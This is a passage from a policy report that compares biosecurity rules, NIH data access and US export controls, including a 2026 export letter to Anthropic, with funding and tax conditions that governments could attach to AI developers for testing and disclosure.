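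Two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, were studying H5N1. This bird flu had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread from person to person. Each team made a virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

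In December 2011, the board recommended that the journals publish the general findings but remove the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The editors were willing to consider this if the government found a way to give the full papers to the scientists and health officials who needed them. Scientists tracking bird flu in Asia, for instance, might want to know which mutations to look for.

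No such system existed, and officials could not build one quickly. They would have had to decide who qualified, check applicants in many countries and keep hundreds of recipients from passing the papers on. By law, a journalist could have requested any copy held by a federal agency. Export rules exempt research that scientists intend to publish, so sending a withheld part of a paper abroad might have required a license. And Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta.

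The dispute continued into 2012:

- In January, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment. It lasted about a year.
- In February, the World Health Organization brought together 22 experts, most of them flu specialists. They concluded that publishing the full papers after a delay would be better than publishing partial versions soon.
- In late March, the board read revised versions and heard new evidence, some of it confidential. It voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publication of Fouchier's main findings.
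- In April, the Dutch government granted Fouchier an export license, which it had insisted that he obtain before publishing.
- *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The board had reasons for changing its mind besides the lack of a sharing system. Fouchier's revised paper made it clearer that the ferrets infected through the air had not died, and the board gave more weight to the value of the data for tracking wild viruses. One member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had planned the March meeting to produce the reversal.

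No known attack has used the papers. That is only weak evidence that publishing them was safe, because few people have the skills to repeat the work and such attacks are very rare. But without a working system for restricted disclosure, the board had to choose between publishing everything and withholding the details from people who could use them to protect the public.

Governments that want private test results from AI developers could face the same choice. Before the first report arrives, the agency should decide who may read it, where to store it and which legal exemption protects it from public requests. It also needs a way to warn people abroad, because if a test shows that a model can break into a particular kind of hospital software, hospitals in other countries need to know too.

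### From a list of germs to a funding ban

The government issued its first policy on dual-use research on March 29, 2012, as the board was meeting to reconsider the papers. The policy covered 15 dangerous germs and toxins, according to *New Policy on Mitigating Risks of Bio Research* (Aftergood, 2012). Agencies had to review risky projects and could classify the work or end its funding. These reviews let officials spot a problem in a proposal or an ongoing experiment, before the results reached a journal.

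A 2014 policy required universities to review such work themselves. That October, the government paused funding for certain experiments that might make the flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in 2017 and introduced a special review for these experiments. The Biden administration combined these rules into a single policy that was due to take effect on May 6, 2025.

The day before, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). It suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a germ more harmful or easier to spread. It also gave officials 120 days to replace the 2024 policy, but they took more than 14 months.

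The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on July 20, 2026. It permanently bars federal money for the most dangerous experiments and sets up a review for borderline ones:

1. The lead scientist states in writing whether the project could produce any of seven outcomes, such as making a germ spread more easily or resist a vaccine.
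2. If it could, the scientist and a committee at the university weigh the risks and benefits and plan how to keep the work from becoming dangerous.
3. A national review body of officials and outside experts recommends whether the agency should fund it, usually within 90 days.
4. If funded research may have crossed the line, the scientist must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours.

The national body can audit up to a quarter of scientists' statements that their work is harmless. A university that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and up to five years of life-science funding. If the university lies about its compliance, the government may also sue it under the False Claims Act for up to three times what the government lost.

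Even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that the policy's vague wording will confuse people about which studies the government will fund, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). An experiment counts as dangerous only if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences," and two sensible committees could easily disagree about which experiments meet that test. The 2012 list of 15 agents was much clearer, but it didn't cover any other germs. AI rules involve a similar choice. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations is easy to apply but misses strong models that took less computing, while a rule for "dangerous models" would cover them but leave developers unsure which models count.

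The policy is also inconsistent about how long agencies have to write their guidance, giving them 120 days in one passage and 180 in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter deadline, which passed on November 17. Research that NIH has flagged as potentially dangerous stays on hold until the agency's guidance is ready. Harvard Medical School's list, which includes changes up to November 16, still describes that research as paused.

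The policy contains few limits on publication. A scientist's safety plan can include warning a journal before submitting a paper, and editors "could consider" a stricter review. The policy is not meant to stop researchers from publishing basic or applied research, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary by ASPR, a federal health agency. After the trouble over H5N1, concentrating on the experiment makes sense, because if an experiment is never done, officials don't have to contain its results.

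US rules mostly exempt research done only on computers. A scientist can use federal money to build an AI model that designs new viruses, unless the project involves a country or organization on a list of security concerns. Review begins when someone proposes to make one of the viruses. But a design can be dangerous before then, because someone elsewhere could read it and try to make the virus. The White House plans to set up a group to monitor this kind of work. Britain's main public research funder, UKRI, covers more of it, at least in its written policy. Its *Statement on research with potential misuse risk* extends to research tools and technologies that overlap with biology.

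### Buying synthetic DNA

A designed virus does no harm until someone makes it, which usually requires synthetic DNA. Laboratories order DNA from specialist companies or print short pieces on a benchtop machine. Some companies have voluntarily checked orders for dangerous sequences since the 2000s.

As a condition of funding, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* required scientists with federal life-science grants to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from companies that screened their orders. But the companies largely attested to their own compliance. President Trump's May 2025 order called for a revised framework within 90 days. More than 400 days after the order, Senator Ossoff's office asked the White House in a letter (2026) whether a new version existed.

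The White House issued the new DNA screening policy on November 5, 2026. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains the main changes in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check who the customer is, report suspicious orders to federal authorities and keep records for at least eight years. Except for limited offline use, new benchtop DNA synthesizers must run only jobs that verified software has approved.

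Grantees must buy DNA only from approved suppliers starting July 13, 2027, and machines starting October 11. NIH's earlier rules apply until then. Health officials will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from a company that trains researchers. This arrangement is sensible because it lets every buyer see which companies are approved but sends reports on suspicious orders only to officials.

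The rule's largest gap is that it covers only federally funded buyers. A privately funded laboratory, a company or an individual can still buy from a supplier that does no screening. Suppose one supplier makes 60 percent of its sales to federally funded laboratories and another makes 2 percent. The first will almost certainly seek approval, and may screen all its customers because running two systems is awkward. The second can give up its few federally funded customers to save the cost of screening, and someone planning an attack would buy from it.

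王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports other weaknesses scientists see in the screening rule. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns that a buyer could split an order into pieces too short to fall under the rule and spread them across several companies. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the rule applies only in the United States and doesn't cover the many benchtop machines already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have enough money for the work.

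Only Congress can extend the screening rules to private buyers. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require every DNA company that sells to American customers to screen its orders, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of DNA companies in signing an open letter calling for such a law (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). DNA companies that already screen have a commercial reason to want the law, since they compete with others that save money by not screening.

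A funding rule can also have effects abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to American customers, even without a treaty. That would help with Gronvall's concern about other countries, but a supplier with no American customers would have little reason to screen.

### Controlled access to genetic data

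Human genetic data are useful to researchers, but someone who has a person's DNA sequence may be able to identify that person and learn about their risk of disease. NIH therefore keeps much of this data in controlled databases such as dbGaP, which has operated since the 2000s. Anyone can read a description of each study, but only approved users can obtain individual participants' records.

An applicant generally has to be a senior researcher at an institution that takes joint responsibility for the data. Students can work with the records under an approved researcher but can't apply themselves. The applicant describes the planned research, and an NIH committee checks that it fits what the participants agreed to. If participants gave their DNA only for diabetes research, the committee should turn down a study of intelligence. Since April 2025, NIH has also refused access to institutions in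 China, Russia and several other countries.

Approved users promise to use the data only for the project described, to keep them secure, and not to identify participants or share the records with anyone who lacks approval. They must report a breach within 24 hours of discovering it. Approval lasts a year, after which they must either renew it or close the project and destroy their copies. NIH publishes the names of approved users with a summary of their research, so outsiders can object to a project even though they can't see the data.

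When a user breaks the agreement, NIH can suspend or end access, and the institution may impose its own penalties. In 2009, Yale researchers retracted a paper because they had published results from controlled data on addiction before an embargo ended. The retraction corrected an unfairness to other scientists who were waiting for the embargo to end. But if the researchers had posted the DNA records online, no penalty could have restored a participant's privacy.

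NIH has also had to change its mind about what is safe to release. It once published summary statistics for groups of participants, but in 2008 scientists showed that someone who already had a person's DNA could sometimes use the statistics to tell whether that person was in a group. NIH took the statistics down but could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. Ten years later, it made most of the statistics public again after concluding that the risk was usually small.

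The example is encouraging for restricted disclosure in AI because a government agency has vetted outside researchers for years while research continued. NIH avoided the problem that defeated the H5N1 plan by deciding who could apply and what they had to promise before any requests arrived. Its task was also simpler because it already held the database's records and its committees could judge each request against a consent form. An AI agency would have no consent form, so it would need its own rules on which research justifies access to a dangerous model.

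Many approved users of genetic data still download copies, so NIH depends on their promises. All of Us, another NIH program, is a better precedent for model weights. Researchers analyze participants' records on the program's own computers and can take away only general results.

Rules on research data already restrict the sharing of some AI models. In 2025, NIH warned users of controlled genetic data that a generative AI model trained on the data might reveal parts of it, and barred them from sharing such a model with people who lacked approval. According to Harvard Medical School, NIH proposed a broader policy on controlled data in December 2025 and is still considering it.

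### How far the comparison reaches

Federal agencies paid for about 55 percent of research at American universities in fiscal year 2023, according to the National Science Foundation's annual survey. A biologist who refuses the agencies' terms may have to close the laboratory. But leading AI developers rely mainly on investors and customers. A company that plans to spend $1 billion on a training run could turn down the $22 million of computing time in the European competition and replace it by spending about 2 percent more.

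This would be a serious weakness if governments gave AI companies only research grants, but they also give much larger tax breaks, and a condition on those could matter even to the richest developers. However, nobody has to approve a depreciation claim in advance, whereas NIH can refuse a proposal before it pays.

Even in biology, funding conditions miss private work. Earlier policies on dangerous pathogens did not cover research without federal funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The July 2026 policy partly addresses this by covering whole institutions. A university that takes any federal life-science money must report risky experiments each year, even if a private donor paid for them, and the government treats the reports as confidential business information where appropriate.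 The policy only encourages companies that take no federal money to follow similar rules, though failing to do so may count against them if they later apply for federal funding.

A condition on AI support could cover the whole company in the same way. A developer that accepted a tax exemption for one data center would have to let officials test all its frontier models, including those it trained elsewhere. As with federal contracts, such a broad duty would need a large benefit in return.

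Governments could also reach private companies by putting the condition on their customers, as the DNA rule does. A government could let federally funded scientists buy AI services only from developers that accept independent testing. Scientists buy a large share of the world's synthetic DNA, so suppliers have a strong reason to keep them as customers. The condition would put less pressure on chatbot companies, because scientists account for much less of their sales.

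## What do export controls show?

Export controls apply to everyone in the United States, so a laboratory can't avoid them by turning down federal money, as it can with most of NIH's conditions. A company may need a government license before it sends certain goods, software or knowledge abroad. These rules can forbid a developer to release something that a grant requires it to publish. They also stop applying to most information once someone has published it.

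### When sharing information is an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Its rules cover both goods and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a product. A company may therefore need a license to email the design of a jet engine part, just as it may need one to ship the part. Whether it needs a license depends on the item, the country, the recipient and the intended use.

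Under *Part 734* of the Bureau of Industry and Security's export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. If a chip company in Texas would need a license to email a design to India, it also needs one to show the design to an engineer from India who works at its Texas office. This doesn't apply to permanent residents of the United States, because the rules don't count them as foreign persons.

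Export rules written with blueprints and software in mind don't fit model weights well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that giving someone direct access to the weights probably counts as releasing technology, since the weights and the architecture together make up the working model.

### Publication as a way out

Export controls stop covering most information once it is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* lists libraries, open conferences and public websites among the ways to publish. A company may therefore need a license to send an unpublished design to an engineer in Shanghai, but generally doesn't need one to post the same design on a public website. The exemption makes some sense, even if the result can look strange, because a license requirement can't keep a published design from anyone.

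A second exemption covers fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. It reflects *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (NSDD-189), a directive that President Reagan signed in September 1985. The Soviet Union was collecting American technology, but a National Academy of Sciences study had found that universities and open science contributed little to the loss. The directive therefore said that fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required secrecy, the funding agency should classify the research, and it should consider the need for classification before awarding the grant.

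The directive made an exception for restrictions in "applicable U.S. Statutes," which can include export control law. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* said at the time that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole. But the advice to decide before awarding the money was sound and also suits AI grants.

The research exemption depends on what the researchers intend. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research meant for publication qualifies even if no journal accepts it. If a company decides to keep a result secret, the export rules apply to that result from then on. A grant that requires publication can therefore help research qualify before anything is published, because it is evidence that the developer intends to publish. A university project with an open-weights condition may well count as fundamental research, though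 a commercial model might not, even with the same condition.

A duty to report to an agency has no such effect. Sending technology to someone in the United States who is not a foreign person isn't an export, and the technology stays under the rules afterward. The table compares several ways a developer could disclose its weights or give access to the model:

| Disclosure | Is it an export? | Do the rules still cover the weights? |
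|---|---|---|
| Anyone may download and share the weights | Generally exempt | No, unless a special exception applies |
| American officials receive a copy | No | Yes |
| A British tester in Washington receives a copy | Yes, a deemed export to Britain | Yes |
| A testing body in London receives a copy | Yes | Yes |
| A foreign customer questions a hosted model | BIS long said no, but treated it as one in June 2026 | Yes |

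An export doesn't always require a license, so the British tester may be allowed to receive the copy without one. But before the weights arrive, an agency that employs foreign experts should check whether it needs a license.

Contracts that allow publication only after a safety test also keep the weights under export controls for longer. The research exemption doesn't apply until researchers are free to publish, and they aren't free to publish if officials can still refuse permission. This is useful because the weights stay protected while officials decide whether they are dangerous.

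### The encryption disputes

In the early 1990s, the State Department controlled strong encryption software as a munition, on the same list as tanks and missiles. In 1991, the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. By then, MIT Press had printed PGP's source code, its human-readable form, as a book. The government restricted exports of the code on disk but not on paper, so anyone abroad could buy the book, scan the pages and rebuild the program. In 1997, volunteers in Europe did this with a later version.

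Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had invented, including its source code. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export license. He sued in 1995, with support from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. In 1996, a federal judge ruled that source code is speech. In 1999, a Ninth Circuit appeals panel ruled 2 to 1 that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment, because officials had almost unlimited discretion, had no firm deadline and faced little judicial review.

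The Ninth Circuit then withdrew that opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case. Before they could, the government loosened the rules in January 2000, and a court eventually dismissed the suit. Bernstein's case therefore left no binding precedent, but another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

EFF now applies the principle that "code is speech" to AI models. The argument is stronger for training recipes and research papers than for model weights. The Ninth Circuit panel relied on the fact that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and it declined to say the same of all software. Recipes and papers also explain ideas, but people don't read weights to learn what a developer was thinking, so a court might well give weights less protection.

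The encryption controls also hurt the people they left with weaker tools. American companies sold browsers abroad with encryption keys of only 40 bits, and in 1995 a French student took eight days to break a message protected by such a key. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted weak keys left over from these rules, which put Americans at risk too. Restricting an AI model that companies use to find and fix software flaws could do similar damage.

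This history shows that governments can't control easily copied files once they are public. It is weaker evidence about unreleased files, because encryption was a particularly hard case. The mathematics was in textbooks, and a good programmer abroad could write an equivalent program in weeks. An outsider who knows how a frontier model works still has to spend perhaps $140 million on computing to train one. Exporting the weights as a printed book would also be impractical. At two characters per byte and 3,000 characters per page, the 500-gigabyte model from the earlier example would take about 330 million pages. The weights are easy to copy only for someone who already has them, so a government has a real chance to control them before the first release and almost none after it.

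Two exceptions to the publication rule show that the government can choose a policy between controlling all published material and exempting all of it. Published encryption software can be exempt only if its source code meets certain conditions, and publishers of unusual kinds of encryption must tell the government where the code is. Files ready to make a gun on a 3D printer stay controlled even after someone posts them online. The gun-file rule would be the closer model for dangerous weights, because officials could at least prosecute someone for posting them.

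### The control on weights that nobody had to obey

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of model weights. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, describes the rule's purpose as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to buyers that accept safety and security measures. The weight controls covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials worried that these models could help amateurs make weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and help governments spy on their citizens. Companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries or territories could get the weights more easily than other companies.

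The rule exempted all published weights. Officials judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed the risks for the time being, and they knew of none above the threshold. They also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, since withholding a model protects little if anyone can download a better one. A subsidy that led to the publication of a very strong model could therefore also have made weaker closed models exempt.

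The rule also applied abroad, to weights that a foreign developer had produced in a data center with controlled American chips. A French company could therefore have needed an American license to send its own model to a customer in India.

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). Two days before that date, the Trump administration told BIS officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The administration said the rule stifled innovation. But the published regulations still contained the rule's text in August 2026, including the part about foreign weights.

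BIS removed the control on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). As of early December, the list of controlled items has no entry for model weights. General rules still prevent a developer from freely sending unpublished weights to an embargoed country, a blacklisted company, or a customer it knows will use them to build weapons. BIS can also send a company a letter requiring a license for a particular item. These letters can be confidential, so outsiders can't be sure that no developer has received one.

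### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic received such a letter on June 12, 2026. It required a license before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which the company had released days earlier. The two are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards removed and went to fewer customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

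The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't sort its users by nationality that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that the alarm came from Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, but the letter gave no details that outsiders could compare with the company's account.

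On June 26, Commerce let selected organizations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls entirely on June 30. By July 1, Fable 5 was widely available, but only American organizations approved by the government could use Mythos 5. The head of BIS later told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

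Lawyers disagree about whether Commerce had the power to do this. The letter relied on a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology, and on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use these grounds against every foreign person. It also notes that BIS had said in three published opinions that using software on someone else's server isn't an export. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some members thought BIS lacked that power.

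Harvard Law Review finds the government's position a considerable stretch, because a customer sees only the model's answers, not its weights or code. The government could reply that a rival can train an imitation on many of those answers, a method called distillation. But the rules don't treat ordinary machine-readable software as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover its source code. Rozenshtein (2026), however, called the legal authority plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, though the facts were murky. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

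The critics have the better argument about remote access, but that argument wouldn't help a developer that wants to publish weights, because someone abroad who downloads them gets the technology itself. Commerce would have a stronger legal case if it sent the developer a letter before publication, even though no control list mentions weights.

The episode may also make developers hesitate to report weaknesses to officials, because a report about one weakness led to a worldwide shutdown within hours. The voluntary testing framework that President Trump had ordered earlier that month will work better if officials say in advance which findings would lead them to restrict a model and how long a developer would have to respond.

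### Controlling chips instead

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took a different approach to remote access, requiring exporters to get a license for advanced chips if they know a data center will use the chips to provide a lot of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from getting around limits on chip shipments by renting the chips in third countries.

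The threshold is 12 million on BIS's scale of computing performance. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach it. On the report's earlier assumptions, those chips could do 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, about a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Data centers that already serve such customers above the BIS threshold have 90 days to get a license.

This rule has a stronger legal basis than the letter to Anthropic because it controls the use of a physical chip that the United States exported, so BIS doesn't have to claim that computing itself is an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the rule narrows but doesn't fully overturn the agency's old position on cloud computing. Chips are also easier to control than weights because chips can't be downloaded.

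One part of the rule closely resembles a disclosure condition. It requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts shipments to qualifying American-owned companies if the exporter reports them to BIS. The exporter avoids a slow license application, and officials learn where the chips went. That information would help officials find large clusters but would be of almost no use to someone who wants to misuse a model.

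### When a grant requires what an export control forbids

Suppose an American developer accepts $22 million of federal computing time. The contract requires it to publish the model's weights by March 1 or repay that amount. On February 20, BIS sends the developer a letter requiring a license before any foreign person can receive the weights. Posting them online would let people everywhere, including foreign persons, download them.

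The developer should first check whether the control applies to publication. Under the 2025 rule it would have had no conflict, because the control would have ceased to apply once it published the weights. But the gun-file exception shows that a control can still apply after publication. If the letter forbids release to foreigners, a lawyer might still argue that publishing is exempt, but the developer would be foolish to test that argument by releasing weights nobody else has. Publication can't be reversed, and a willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison.

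The export control would override the duty to publish. A funding agency can't use a contract to permit something that export law forbids, and American courts generally excuse a party from a promise that the government has since made illegal. The agency might still demand the $22 million back if the contract offers repayment as the alternative to publishing, because repayment is legal.

A foreign grant makes the conflict worse. If the computing time came from a program like the European competition, which requires open weights, a European court might not accept an American letter as an excuse. Under the American rules, complying with either American or foreign law doesn't excuse a breach of the other. The developer might have to withhold the weights to comply with American law and repay the European grant as a result.

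A short clause in the grant could prevent most of this:

> The developer will notify the funder and the export control agency 60 days before publishing the weights. If an export control or other binding order forbids publication, the duty to publish is suspended and the developer owes no repayment for the delay. The developer will apply for any available license and continue all other disclosures that the law allows. When the restriction ends, publication will still depend on the safety test in this agreement.

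The 60 days' notice gives officials time to object before the weights are public, and keeps the developer from rushing them out to escape a control it expects. The contract should also deny the waiver to a developer that asked for the restriction to keep a valuable model to itself. If officials refuse a license, they should have to give reasons and allow an appeal, since the lack of such safeguards troubled the judges in Bernstein's case.

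The agency would still get some disclosure for its $22 million while publication is on hold. The developer could let American testers examine the weights on a secure computer and could report its own test results to officials, because neither would be an export.

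## Would developers accept the conditions, and can governments enforce them?

A developer can avoid all of these contract terms by turning down the support. It has a reason to accept a disclosure condition only if the support is worth more than the cost of complying plus the loss it expects from disclosing:

S > C + L

Here S is the value of the support, C is the cost of preparing reports and hosting testers, and L is the developer's expected loss once others have the information, such as sales that go to a rival. L excludes harm to the public, so a developer may accept a condition that endangers other people and refuse one that would protect them.

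### What tax relief on $10 billion of equipment is worth

Suppose a company buys $10 billion of servers in Virginia. The sales tax is 5.3 percent in most of the state and 6 percent in Northern Virginia, according to Compute Law Blog's *Virginia property and equipment tax for AI data centers* (2026). At the lower rate, the exemption saves the company $530 million.

Full first-year depreciation is worth less than it appears. It cuts the first year's federal tax by $2.1 billion, but the company would get the same $2.1 billion under the five-year schedule, only later. Assume a tax rate of 21 percent, a discount rate of 8 percent a year, and no discount on the first year's deduction. The slower deductions are then worth 87.6 percent as much as the immediate one:

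0.20 + 0.32/1.08 + 0.192/1.08² + 0.1152/1.08³ + 0.1152/1.08⁴ + 0.0576/1.08⁵ ≈ 0.876

$2.1 billion × (1 − 0.876) ≈ $260 million

At a discount rate of 4 percent, the benefit falls to about $140 million. Adding the federal and state savings together would overstate the total, because the company could have deducted the sales tax from its federal taxable income.

Now suppose the company is a leading developer that expects its next model to earn $8 billion in profit over a year, before a better one replaces it. The table gives invented costs for four conditions that Virginia might attach to the $530 million:

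| Condition | Cost of complying | Expected loss | Worth accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly energy and water reports | $1 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Private testing alongside the developer's own tests | $20 million | $10 million | Yes |
| Private testing that delays release by 30 days | $20 million | $668 million | No |
| Publishing the weights | $5 million | $4 billion | No |

The 30-day delay would cost the developer $658 million in profit on this model if the lost sales never return. This is another reason to start the tests during training and to delay the release only if they find a problem.

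A developer that suspects its model is dangerous has more to lose from testing than a careful rival, so the developers that officials most need to test are the most likely to refuse. Publishing the names of companies that accept would put some pressure on the others, but a company may refuse for innocent reasons, such as having little use for the tax break.

### Who accepts open-weight conditions

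How much a developer loses by publishing weights depends on how good its model is. In the example, the leading developer would lose half its profit because anyone could run the model without paying for it. A developer whose model would earn only $20 million might lose $10 million, so $22 million of free computing time would be a good offer. It might lose nothing if it is little known, since it may gain customers when people try its model.

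Publicly funded computing time is also worth more to a developer that can't get it elsewhere. A large company can rent or build its own cluster, but a start-up without investors may have no other way to train a big model. Support that requires open weights therefore mostly attracts developers that are behind, short of chips, or both.

The European and South Korean programs fit this pattern but are imperfect evidence for it. Neither supports a developer of one of the world's leading models, but both set out to support local companies, and nobody knows whether OpenAI would have turned down the European prize.

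This selection limits the danger from publication, since weaker models are less useful to attackers. It also limits what officials learn, because the most capable models stay outside the program. The selection can fail if a subsidized developer unexpectedly catches up. Suppose a start-up accepts the $22 million and then trains a model that would earn it $8 billion if the weights stayed private. If the contract lets the start-up repay the money instead of publishing, it will repay. A $22 million clawback would enforce publication only when keeping the weights private is worth less than that.

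For a dangerous model, that may be a good result. But a government that wants to control whether the weights are released should not let the developer choose between publishing and paying. It could require the developer to keep a copy of the weights on the public computer, under the secure-access terms described earlier, and allow neither side to release them without a safety test.

### The next-best offer

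A state competes with other places for the same data center. If two states each waive $530 million and have equally good land and power, but only one asks for a disclosure that costs the company $30 million, the company will choose the other. The acceptance rule should therefore count only how much better the state's whole offer is than the next-best one, which may be far less than $530 million. If electricity in the state asking for the disclosure would save the company $50 million more than electricity in the other, the state can still ask for it.

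*Data Center Growth* (Hiatt, 2026), a briefing for Utah lawmakers, compares incentives in nearby states. Nevada cuts the sales tax to 2 percent and waives up to 75 percent of the property tax. Colorado and New Mexico offer no incentive, and Arizona has paused its exemption for three years. Route Fifty's *Most states don’t disclose which companies get data center incentives, report finds* (2025) describes heavy competition between states for projects that often have code names and nondisclosure agreements. This secrecy makes it hard for a state to learn what its rivals have offered, so it may give up a condition that the company would have accepted.

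People disagree about how much the tax breaks affect where companies build data centers. Kasia Tarczynska of Good Jobs First told The Utah Investigative Journalism Project (*Mystery price tag*, 2026) that companies choose sites mainly for electricity, land, fiber connections and climate, and consider subsidies late in the process. Khara Boender of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, pointed to a 2019 review by Virginia's legislative auditors, which found that most of the state's data center investment would not have happened there without the exemption.

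The answer matters less for disclosure than it seems, because a state's leverage is limited either way. If Tarczynska is right, a state can attach conditions without driving many projects away, but companies can refuse the money and build anyway. If Boender is right, companies will accept more to keep the exemption, but a state that asks for too much will lose the investment. The Virginia finding also predates the AI boom, and developers short of electricity may now care less about tax.

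Developers may be getting fewer unconditional offers. Lawmakers in at least 25 states introduced bills in 2026 to repeal or restrict data center subsidies, and eight states passed them, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. A state that keeps its subsidy but adds a disclosure condition loses fewer projects when its neighbors offer no subsidy.

Technology companies have also offered to take fewer subsidies, keep fewer secrets or pay host communities more, according to an October Associated Press story summarized in Mongabay's *Facing pushback on data centers, tech giants are promising hosts more money* (2026). Officials at Google and Meta said they were trying to be more open with communities where they want to build.

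For a story Mother Jones (2026) published in April, Inside Climate News asked Microsoft and Google how much their sales-tax exemptions in North Carolina were worth. Microsoft referred the reporters to a web page about its investments, and Google did not respond. If the companies keep their new promises, residents may learn more about water and power, but a state will have less to withhold from a company that won't discuss its models.

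A federal condition would avoid the competition between states, because bonus depreciation applies in all of them. A company could escape the condition only by building abroad or giving up the deduction. Hiatt describes a bill introduced in June 2026, H.R. 9262, that would make federal tax incentives depend on a public, enforceable agreement with the host community. The bill doesn't concern AI models, but Congress could attach a disclosure condition to the same incentives. The deduction, worth $260 million on $10 billion of servers, would be enough to get energy reports and well-timed testing from the developer in the example.

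Governments also need to set the terms before a company builds. In February 2026, Virginia's House of Delegates passed a bill that would have tied the exemption to clean energy and given existing data centers a year to comply. The Data Center Coalition objected that the bill changed the rules for projects already built or under way, and the bill had failed by May, according to Compute Law Blog.

### When the landlord gets the tax break

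Much of the tax relief goes to landlords and cloud companies that know little about the models in their data centers. A condition on that relief, like the testing term in the revoked Biden order, may therefore bind the wrong company.

Virginia's exemption offers a way around this problem. The operator signs an agreement with the state on behalf of itself and its tenants, and they can meet the investment and job targets together. Because the tenants also benefit from the tax break, the state could require them to disclose too.

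The simplest case is a tenant that buys its own servers. If a developer buys $8 billion of the $10 billion of equipment, it saves $424 million at Virginia's lower rate. The state could withhold the exemption on those purchases until the developer signs its own disclosure agreement. The landlord would keep the exemption for its generators and cooling equipment whether or not the developer signed.

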